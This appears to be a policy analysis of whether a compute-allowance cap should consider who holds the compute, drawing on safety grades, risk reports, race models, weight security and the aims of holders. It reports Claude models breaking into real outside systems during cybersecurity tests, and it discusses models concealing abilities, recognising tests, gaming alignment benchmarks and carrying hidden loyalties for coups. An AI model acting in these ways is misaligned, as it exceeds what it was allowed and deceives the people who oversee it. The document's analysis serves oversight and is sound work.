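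| | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F |
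| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The risk assessment domain covers a company's own tests and its use of outside testers. The current harms domain covers safety benchmarks, safeguards, past incidents and military use. A safety framework is a company's published account of which risks it looks for, what level of danger triggers a response and who decides. The existential safety domain covers plans, monitoring and research for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The table omits two domains, governance and information sharing, which together make up a third of the overall score.

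These grades partly reflect concrete differences. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework. xAI has one, but no procedure linking a breach of its danger thresholds to a release decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews risks, but the company's leaders can override it. The reviewers also criticized the top-graded companies. They faulted Anthropic for describing its thresholds in words rather than numbers, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as danger approached. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety commitments are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

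Scores like these are not a sound basis for charging low-scoring companies more for compute. They rank companies but don't measure how much the companies differ in expected harm. Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, but this doesn't mean that a unit of compute is eight times safer at Anthropic. The ranking also depends on which practice is graded. The two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, score higher than Meta on current harms but lower on risk assessment. The scores also leave out how capable a company's models are. A developer with poor practices and a weak model may be fairly harmless today but become dangerous once it buys a large block of allowances.

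The index is also limited because the institute relies mostly on what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice, that it can't verify companies' claims, and that it couldn't assess their spending on protecting model weights. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. The four that didn't, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, hold the bottom four places. This may be because careless companies also tend to be secretive, or because secrecy itself lowers a company's grade. Comparing the index with other ratings is of limited help because they share material. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates published safety frameworks, supplied both the indicators and much of the evidence for that domain of the index, although the institute's panel did its own scoring.

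### Low risk is hard to verify even at an open company

Disclosure alone would not enable a regulator to judge a holder's safety practices. Anthropic is a good test of this, since it has the index's highest grade for information sharing. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins with misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, that severe and general misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its monitoring would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's previous report rated the risk "very low".

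METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Anthropic's internal version of the report contained examples missing from the public one, and after seeing them METR had a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the published evidence would have supported.

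If a developer is safe because its models are limited, a regulator can no longer rely on that safety once the developer buys compute allowances on the market to train a more capable model. The regulator needs to know how the developer will behave with more compute than it has ever had, and a clean record with less compute is only partial evidence of that.

METR also called its review relatively lightweight, since it worked only from the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had much more access in later work on another risk, AI that speeds up AI research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help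 competitors. Even with the unredacted evidence, METR found that much of it had several plausible readings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's record shows that a diligent company can miss safety problems. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed some relevant transcripts, and the company found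 a fourth case in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Its August risk report also disclosed that a gap in the filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

The public knows about these failures because Anthropic looked for and reported them. A company that never looked would have fewer known incidents, so any system that made compute more expensive for developers with more known incidents would reward developers for not looking.

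Better audits would help, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model trustworthy or has taught it to do well on the benchmark. An authority that required an outside audit before each purchase would face the same difficulty. It would also have little comparable evidence on the companies that worry it most. The participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside developers, were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are also the top four in the index.

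### Whom to favour when developers are racing

Suppose the regulator could tell careful developers from careless ones. It would seem obvious that it should steer compute to the careful. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that this is often right when the difference between developers is large and can be wrong when it is small. (Robert Trager has since joined the panel that grades companies for the AI Safety Index.)

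In their model, several developers compete to be first with a new technology. Each buys compute at a price r per unit and splits it between performance and safety. If P is the compute a developer spends on performance and S the compute it spends on safety, its levels of performance p and safety s are

p = B × P^β

s = A × S^α / p^θ

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and β and α measure how quickly the work improves with more compute. The number θ measures the trade-off between safety and capability. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. Capability helps safety if θ is negative, as it might be for a self-driving car that nobody would buy unless it were both capable and safe.

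The safety level s represents odds. A developer with s equal to 9 has a 9 in 10 chance of not causing a disaster. A developer's chance of winning the contest is its share of everyone's performance, so a developer with p equal to 6 against a single rival with 4 wins 60% of the time. The winner receives a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses an amount d. A developer therefore tries to maximize

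(chance that it wins and no disaster occurs) − d × (chance of a disaster) − r × (S + P)

Spending on performance raises its chance of winning. Spending on safety protects everyone, but the developer pays for it alone.

Jensen and colleagues first ask what happens when compute becomes cheaper for identical developers. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with s equal to 9 doubles its compute for both safety and performance. Its s is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 0.5, s rises to about 10.7 and the chance that this developer causes a disaster falls from 10% to 8.5%. If θ is 1.5, s falls to about 7.6 and the chance rises to 11.7%. In general, more expensive compute makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that performance grows faster than safety as both get more compute. This result concerns the total amount of compute, and it gives some support to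 a cap when safety grows more slowly than performance.

The results on whom to favour depend on who can cause the disaster. A careful developer might be 95% safe and its rival 80% safe, with equal chances of winning. If either can cause a disaster whether or not it wins, the chance of one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%. If only the winner can, the chance is 12.5%. Raising the careful developer's chance of winning to 80%, with all else unchanged, leaves the risk at 24% in the first case, because the loser is as dangerous as before, but lowers it to 8% in the second. Helping the careful developer win is therefore much more useful if only the winner can cause a disaster.

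Other conditions don't stay the same, because the rival responds. Jensen and colleagues consider a regulator that subsidizes one developer's compute, usually by halving its price, and compare the results.

A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the regulator wants, provided that developers lose something when a disaster happens. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend its subsidized compute on safety instead of speed. A smaller subsidy, however, can make a disaster more likely. The result also requires the prize to be fixed. If a developer gains from reaching advanced AI sooner, even without rivals, it will keep spending on performance.

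Suppose one developer, the leader, is better at turning compute into performance. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the leader is safer than subsidizing its rival whenever θ is above −1. If any developer can cause one, the safer choice depends on how steep the trade-off is. When it is steep, both developers are tempted to skimp on safety, and a larger advantage lets the leader be more careful, so subsidizing the leader is safer than subsidizing the laggard. Subsidizing the laggard is safer when the trade-off is mild, because both developers are willing to spend on safety until a widening gap forces the laggard to spend less. At the steepest trade-offs in the paper's example, subsidizing neither developer is safest.

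The result most relevant to identity concerns developers who disagree about how hard safety is. In the example, the true value of A is 10. The careful developer knows this, but its rival believes A is higher and therefore that a little spending on safety is enough. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is sufficiently overconfident, subsidizing the careful developer is better than subsidizing the rival, whatever the other numbers are. If the rival is only a little overconfident, subsidizing the rival can be safer. If any developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the careful one isn't guaranteed to be better, even when their beliefs differ greatly.

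Subsidizing the more careful developer can backfire, as an appendix to the paper shows for developers who would lose different amounts in a disaster. The developer with less to lose responds more strongly to competition. When the regulator subsidizes its careful rival, this developer cuts safety to keep up, and the rival's safety may not rise enough to compensate. With invented numbers, suppose the subsidy raises the careful developer from 95% to 96% safe and pushes the other from 80% down to 77%. If either can cause a disaster, the risk rises from 24% to about 26%. Subsidizing the reckless developer instead would ease the pressure on it, and the careful one would not cut safety as much to catch up. In one of the paper's examples, where one developer would lose twice as much as the other, subsidizing the one with less to lose is safer at every value of θ. Other values of A and B reverse this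 when θ is high.

These are numerical results from a stylized model in which developers choose once, know everything about each other and cannot leave the race. Jensen and colleagues had a computer adjust each developer's spending in response to its rivals' spending until no developer wanted to change, then checked each claim at many combinations of values. They describe the claims as robust observations, not mathematical proofs.

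The model is about compute prices, but a transfer of allowances under a cap works differently because it takes compute away from the rival, whereas a subsidy leaves the rival free to buy as much as before. Using the same formulas, suppose a rival that is 80% safe loses a fifth of its compute and keeps the same split between safety and performance, with α and β at 0.5. Its chance of causing a disaster rises from 20% to about 21% if θ is 0.5, because it has less compute for safety, and falls to about 19% if θ is 1.5, because a less capable system is easier to make safe. The rival might also change its split, and nobody can say in general which effect would be larger.

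The warning about small differences probably also applies to allowances, since a rival under competitive pressure is just as tempted to cut corners when its competitor has more allowances as when its competitor is subsidized. It would be rash to move compute from OpenAI to Anthropic because their safety grades are C and C+. A transfer from a developer that does almost no testing to one that does a lot is easier to defend, particularly if it is large enough to stop the careless developer from competing.

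### If nobody can build it safely

All of this assumes that careful developers are enough safer than careless ones to matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny this for the most extreme risk, arguing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers understand the training process but do not write the resulting weights and can barely read them. Because training rewards behaviour, a system may behave well in training for reasons nobody intended. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced a species that invented contraception. They argue that a superintelligence with unintended aims would have uses for the matter and energy people depend on, and would be able to take them. Developers usually learn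 from their failures, but the first serious failure here would leave them no chance to try again.

In terms of Jensen and colleagues' model, Yudkowsky and Soares think that A is close to zero with present methods. Suppose a developer does a great deal of safety work and reaches an s of 0.01, or about a 1% chance of avoiding disaster. If α is 0.5 and performance is unchanged, doubling its safety compute raises that chance to about 1.4%. At odds this low, it hardly matters who wins. The danger depends mainly on whether anyone has enough compute to build a superintelligence, so a regulator should watch total compute or the largest run and worry much less about the names on a register.

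The objection applies only to the risk from superintelligence. A model well short of that can still help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, and the developer's testing and safeguards make an obvious difference to those risks. The holder's intentions matter even for superintelligence, because a holder that would use its compute for weather forecasting, or would stop when it saw danger, is safer than one determined to continue.

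In his November essay, Amodei recalls that people used to compare building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and he argues that the chance instead depends on the builders. Whether they lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something seems wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be built safely. He also argues that one careful company improves the others, because competitors copy its methods and have to match its practices to recruit staff.

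Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimistic view without arguing for it. The objection is fair on the central point. It is easy to accept that developers' choices affect the risk, but it doesn't follow that the best available choices make the risk small. Mowshowitz put the disagreement more usefully in his earlier post, where he said that Anthropic's approach looks good if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond those methods.

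Lifland takes a position between the two. He thinks the risk can be made very small, but only after many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown required, so he expects an international agreement will probably be necessary. On this view, care does change the odds, but it includes waiting longer than any company could alone, and limiting everyone's compute would reduce the risk more than choosing buyers carefully.

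A regulator can act without settling the argument. Suppose it gives a 40% chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right and disaster is certain whoever builds superintelligence. If they are wrong, a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing disaster and a careless one 20%. The overall chance is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 43%, with the careful developer and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.20, or 52%, with the careless one. Choosing the careful developer lowers the risk by 9 points, while making sure that nobody builds it yet lowers the risk by at least 43. Identity still matters unless the regulator is certain that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but with numbers anything like these the cap matters far more. The calculation leaves out the benefits of building, and many people who accept the numbers would reject the conclusion for that reason.

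Evidence could shift these probabilities. Researchers could plant hidden aims in models, test whether teams who don't know the aims can find and remove them, and then repeat the test with more capable models. If careful teams kept succeeding where careless ones failed, that would support the view that care changes the odds. If careful teams also began to fail as the models improved, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Comparing how often developers with better and worse practices have serious incidents at the same level of capability would also help, provided that someone searched equally hard for incidents at each developer.

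Good results can make the pessimistic view less likely but cannot refute it, because every such experiment uses a system weaker than the one in question. The limitations listed in Anthropic's August report include the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, and that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. If the most careful developers failed repeatedly even with weaker models, that would be strong evidence for the pessimistic view.

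## The security of the holder's model weights

A developer's testing, monitoring and safeguards protect the public only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without those protections. An allowance can therefore benefit someone who never bought it. If the holder surrenders a thousand allowances to train a model, a thief who copies the weights gets the same model without surrendering any.

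Model weights are a file, so a thief who copies them gains a working model while the victim keeps the original. Carbon markets have no counterpart to this, because a stolen allowance still covers only one ton and the victim can no longer use it.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND explains why weights are worth stealing. A rival needs data, algorithms and a great deal of compute to reproduce a leading model. Somebody who already has the weights needs only enough compute to run the model and to know its architecture, the structure that the weights fill in. The architecture is hard to keep secret because an engineer can memorize it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It warns that a thief could remove the model's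 safeguards and distribute the altered version widely, and that theft by a rival country could erase years of technological advantage.

### How security can reverse a ranking

Suppose two companies, holder A and holder B, would each use a block of allowances to train an equally capable model. A is more careful, so its own use carries an expected harm of 2, against 6 for B. But A's weights have a 30% chance of theft, and B's have a 5% chance. If a theft would lead to harm of 50, the totals are

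A: 2 + 0.30 × 50 = 17

B: 6 + 0.05 × 50 = 8.5

A regulator who looked only at how the companies use their models would choose A and double the expected harm.

The reversal depends on how much harm a thief could do. A is still the better holder if the harm after theft is below 16, which might be true of a fairly weak model. A would also be the better holder if it cut its chance of theft below 13%, so the regulator might do better to make A improve its security than to send the allowances to B.

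If companies A and B both train the model, a thief needs to steal only one copy. If the risk of theft is 30% for A and 5% for B, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.70 × 0.95, or 33.5%. B's good security does little to protect the public, because A's copy is just as useful to a thief. A regulator who spreads compute among many holders to stop any of them from dominating also gives thieves more targets.

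Theft would also hurt the holder, so it has some reason to guard its weights, but probably not enough. If a theft would cost A 5 in lost business, A would spend at most 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 to remove a risk that costs everyone else 15.

### RAND's five security levels

To compare the security of companies A and B, a regulator needs a scale. The usual one comes from RAND's report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. It also listed 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories that include software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and military takeover.

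The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route against an average technology company. Eight routes seemed infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. From these estimates and further rounds of consultation, RAND worked out the measures needed to stop each class. Each of the resulting security levels, SL1 to SL5, includes all the measures of the levels below it.

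| Level | Attacks that a system at this level can probably stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and completely untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, records of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
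| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because weights are much larger than answers. A model with half a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte, while a text answer takes up very little space. Copying the model at one megabyte per second would take more than 11 days. RAND's experts argued about whether such limits would stop thieves and whether they would obstruct legitimate use.

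A company can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another. Excellent software defences won't help if an employee takes a bribe, and SL2 doesn't cover insiders. Companies with identical defences may also run different risks if they are in different countries. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret, and notes that companies find it much harder to protect them from intelligence services that use state power in their own country.

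The experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, cites American government standards for secure rooms and for preventing electromagnetic leaks.

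### Where the leading developers stand

Companies don't announce their RAND level, so outsiders have to estimate it. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article from around mid-2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. If these estimates are right, the best-defended companies can probably keep out criminals but not a determined state.

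Anthropic put its ASL-3 security standard into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The standard is meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a December review of twelve developers. Anthropic left protection against theft by states to a later standard. The review faulted the company for not setting a numerical threshold for its security.

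The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2026, requires protection against insiders. It recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and it refers to RAND's SL4, as Mowshowitz notes with approval in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of completing "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. The company's decision in November to delay a training run partly for security reasons suggests that it was not satisfied with its existing security.

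Less information is available about other developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that weight security is a standard component of the policies published by twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but these policies are only promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that security varies across the industry and that some developers have made no public commitments about it.

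### Theft, open release and imitation

A holder can lose exclusive control of a model in three ways. Someone may steal the weights, the holder may publish them, or a rival may train its own model to imitate the original.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted at least one earlier case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked permanently. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that weights are safe, because many of RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of never became public.

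A smaller case followed in October 2026, when attackers twice broke into systems used by Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that, for a limited set of accounts, the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Yang (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news report, lists unfinished model weights among the exposed data. These customers' models were far less valuable to a thief than a leading developer's newest system. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators attributed the first attack to a well-known criminal group seeking money. The second break-in came through an outside cloud provider, so a regulator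 who checks only the allowance holder's own defences could miss the weak point.

Thieves may also steal the methods used to build a model. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Ding had copied more than two thousand pages of confidential AI documents in 2022 and 2023. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* says such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. Under a cap, a better training method would let a thief build a more capable model with the same number of allowances.

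Releasing a model's weights openly is a deliberate choice. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that it had run GLM 5.2 on its own machines for a sensitive security analysis. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone may download, developed by the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), one advantage of running the model in-house was that no sensitive data had to leave the company.

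For a regulator, a holder that intends to publish its weights has a 100% chance of losing control of them. If copying led to harm of 50, holder A's total would rise from 17 to 52. The harm may be much smaller than after a theft, though, because a developer can publish only models that would do little damage in anyone's hands and can prepare safeguards before release, while a thief has no reason to do either. Open release also reduces the value of other companies' security, because a thief gains very little by stealing a closed model once an open one matches it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States.

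A developer can imitate a rival's model with access only to its answers. It asks the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA said that six companies based in China had done this on an industrial scale to the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, so the holder also has to watch its customers. An imitator would still need allowances to train its model if the cap applied to it, but it would save much of the original developer's effort, and the original developer would have surrendered the allowances for producing the answers.

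### What a cap does to a thief

A cap that covered every chip would also limit thieves, because they need chips to run a stolen model. But running a model takes far less compute than training it. On Bornstein and Bedi's figures, the original developer needed a thousand allowances of 10²⁴ operations to train the model, while a thief could ask it 1.25 billion questions with one allowance.

The thief wouldn't need a large data centre either. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. A hundred of these chips, running at 40% of that speed, would take about nine and a half months to use up one allowance and could answer more than four million questions a day. A regulator who monitored only large data centres would not notice them.

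The cap would still restrict what the thief could do. An AI agent uses much more compute in a day's work than it takes to answer a single question. If a day's work took as much as 10,000 questions, the same hundred chips could run about 430 agents at a time. That may be enough to attack one company's network, but it is a small number for attacking thousands of companies at once or overtaking a leading AI developer. A cap therefore helps most against harms that grow with the number of copies running, and much less when a few correct answers would be enough, as they might be for someone trying to make a pathogen. In the earlier example, the cap would have to cut the harm after theft from 50 to below 16, or by more than two-thirds, for A to become the better holder again.

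Even this protection depends on the thief having few allowances. Another large developer could run the stolen model on compute it already holds, and a state outside the cap would need no allowances. Criminals may be able to use other people's allowances. Greig describes a wave of attacks in which hackers hijack companies' access to language models, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day.

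A cap may also make theft more tempting. If allowances are scarce, a rival that steals a model can run it with the thousand allowances it would have needed for training. Tightening the cap makes those allowances worth more, so a regulator that does so should expect more attempts at theft and may need to require better security at the same time.

### Security and secrecy

Strong security makes a holder harder to inspect. At the higher levels, RAND recommends isolating the weights from outside networks, supervising everyone who goes near them and restricting knowledge of how the defences work. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which would leave fewer employees in a position to notice and report misuse. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, notes that anyone can download and inspect an open model, whereas outsiders can reach a closed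 one only through channels that its developer controls. Those channels reveal little about what the developer does with the model internally.

Letting inspectors in also creates risks, because each inspector with a login is another person a thief can bribe or impersonate. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 a group of unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given to a contractor. They could use the model but did not get its weights.

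A regulator can reduce this conflict by having inspectors work on the holder's premises, using the same copy-resistant software as the staff. SL4 also requires hardware that protects the records of who used the weights and how. If those records included the tasks the holder gave its models, inspectors could check the tasks without taking away a copy of anything worth stealing. This would work only if the holder agreed to keep full records and show them to outsiders. A government with a secret military programme would probably refuse, even though its weights might be the best guarded.

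## The holder's strategic aims

A government with a secret military programme could follow every precaution discussed so far. It could test its model thoroughly, watch it closely and keep the weights on an isolated network, then use the model to break into a neighbour's power grid. These precautions would make things worse for the neighbour, because the model would reliably do what its operators wanted and the neighbour couldn't get a copy to help defend itself.

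In the earlier comparison of two companies, holder B came out ahead of holder A because its weights were harder to steal. Its expected harm was 8.5, against 17 for A. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that B wants its model for cyberattacks that would cost other people 40. B's total becomes

8.5 + 0.30 × 40 = 20.5

and A is the better holder again. An inspector could approve B's tests and B's security without learning any of this.

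A holder's purpose affects how much harm to expect from its compute. By contrast, the CO2 from a power station warms the planet by the same amount whether the owner sells the electricity to a hospital or to a missile factory.

### Trade with allies and rivals

Governments faced a version of this problem long before AI. Trade lets a country specialize in what it does best and buy other things more cheaply, which frees workers and money for new factories or for its army. Gowa and Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, called the effect on other countries' safety a security externality. Trading with an adversary makes a country less safe because it strengthens a possible enemy, while trading with an ally makes it safer because the ally's strength helps to defend both countries.

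A simple way to write this is

value of a sale to the seller's country = its own gain + w × the buyer's gain

where w is positive for an ally and negative for a rival. Suppose the seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 15. If the buyer is an ally and w is 0.5, the sale is worth 17.5 to the seller's country. If the buyer is a rival and w is −1, the sale is worth −5, and the seller's government has a reason to stop a deal that both companies want.

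Gowa and Mansfield concluded that free trade should be more common within alliances than across them. They also expected alliances to matter more when the world has two great powers than when it has several. With only two blocs, an ally is less likely to change sides and take its new strength with it. They tested these ideas on trade between major powers over 80 years beginning in 1905. Alliances had a large and statistically significant effect on trade, and the effect was stronger in the two-bloc world.

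Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, later noted that studies of alliances and trade had produced inconsistent results. Even a consistent pattern could have other causes, since governments that get on well tend both to sign treaties and to trade with each other.

This uncertainty matters less for compute than for most goods. Imported grain helps an army only indirectly, by freeing farm workers who might become soldiers. A government can use compute directly for military purposes. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

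Under a cap, selling to a rival harms the seller's country even more, because the country can't replace an allowance by making another, as it could with a chip. Suppose two rival states hold 60 and 40 allowances, and a company in the first sells 5 to a company in the second. The holdings become 55 and 45, so the first state's lead shrinks from 20 to 10, a drop of twice the number of allowances sold.

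If an allowance is worth 10 to the seller and 13 to the buyer, the companies share a gain of 3 on each one. Each sale also shrinks the first government's lead by two units. If that government values each unit at 2, it loses 4 per allowance and will want to block the sale. But the second government gains the same 4. A regulator acting for the whole world would cancel the loss against the gain and allow the sale. It would refuse only if it believed that the second state was more likely than the first to do harm with its compute, and the two states will never agree on which is more likely to do so.

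### Companies and small groups

A holder may also threaten its own country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. Coup leaders have always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, and a coup can fail because enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do the helpers' work would remove that check.

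Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could have military systems built to obey one person instead of the law. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone, and those systems might pass it on to the successors they help build. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

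These risks exist even if the developer is careful. A model that helps an executive plan a coup as instructed is aligned in the usual sense. Tight security might help the plotters by keeping out people who could discover a model's hidden loyalty. A regulator judging a private buyer would therefore want to know who inside the company can instruct its most capable models, and whether anyone else would notice or could refuse.

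The amount of compute the buyer already has also matters, because one of the dangers is a single holder having sole access. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected harm from each holder is 90 times the square of its share of all compute. Three holders with a third each give a total of 30. If one has two-thirds and the others a sixth each, the total is 45, and if a single holder has everything, it is 90. A sale from a small holder to the largest one can therefore raise the risk even if both are equally trustworthy. Concentration has the opposite effect on the security of model weights, where more holders give thieves more targets.

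A government that screens compute buyers has its own aims, and its leaders could use their power of approval to reward supporters, deny compute to a critic's company or reserve the best compute for the security services. Davidson and colleagues want several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has exclusive access. By the same reasoning, no single office should control the list of approved buyers, especially one that also buys compute for the army.

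### Why aims resist a single score

A regulator could in principle give each company a single security score, because a thief who uses a stolen model to make a pathogen threatens everyone. But a hostile holder usually threatens some people much more than others, as the missile buyer did in the auction model, so a single score can't describe the threat it poses.

García-Alonso and Hartley (1999), in *Export Controls, Market Structure and International Coordination*, looked at how to add up the danger from exports of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. Let q1, q2 and so on be the military capability that each exporting country sells. The simplest rule is

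loss of security = q1 + q2 + ...

They point out that this kind of sum suits global warming, where every product counts by the CO2 it produces. It doesn't suit powerful computers. A country with many slow machines still can't do what it could with one machine fast enough to simulate a nuclear test, so a better rule may be

loss of security = the largest of q1, q2, ...

Even this rule does not account for who receives the computer. García-Alonso and Hartley ask whether exporting countries would be safer if only India had such computers or if India and Pakistan both did, and they find no clear answer. Selling only to India would keep the computers to one country, but because the two are in an arms race, it could also upset the balance between them and make Pakistan willing to pay more for the same technology.

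The same difficulty would affect a market in compute. In this invented example, P and Q are rival powers, and R is a smaller ally of P. Each row shows the harm one state expects from a block of allowances, depending on who holds it. A negative number means the state would feel safer.

| | If P holds the block | If Q holds it | If R holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to P | 0 | 50 | −10 |
| Harm to Q | 50 | 0 | 30 |
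| Harm to R | −10 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 80 | 20 |

A sale to R reassures P and threatens Q. Learning more about R might not settle their disagreement, because both may be right. R might use its models to guard P's networks and to spy on Q's.

Suppose the three states try to write a common list of approved buyers. If each can veto any name, the list is empty, since every possible holder frightens at least one of the others. If they decide by majority, P and R approve each other and exclude Q. Q then has little reason to stay in the system, and if it leaves, the cap no longer limits its compute.

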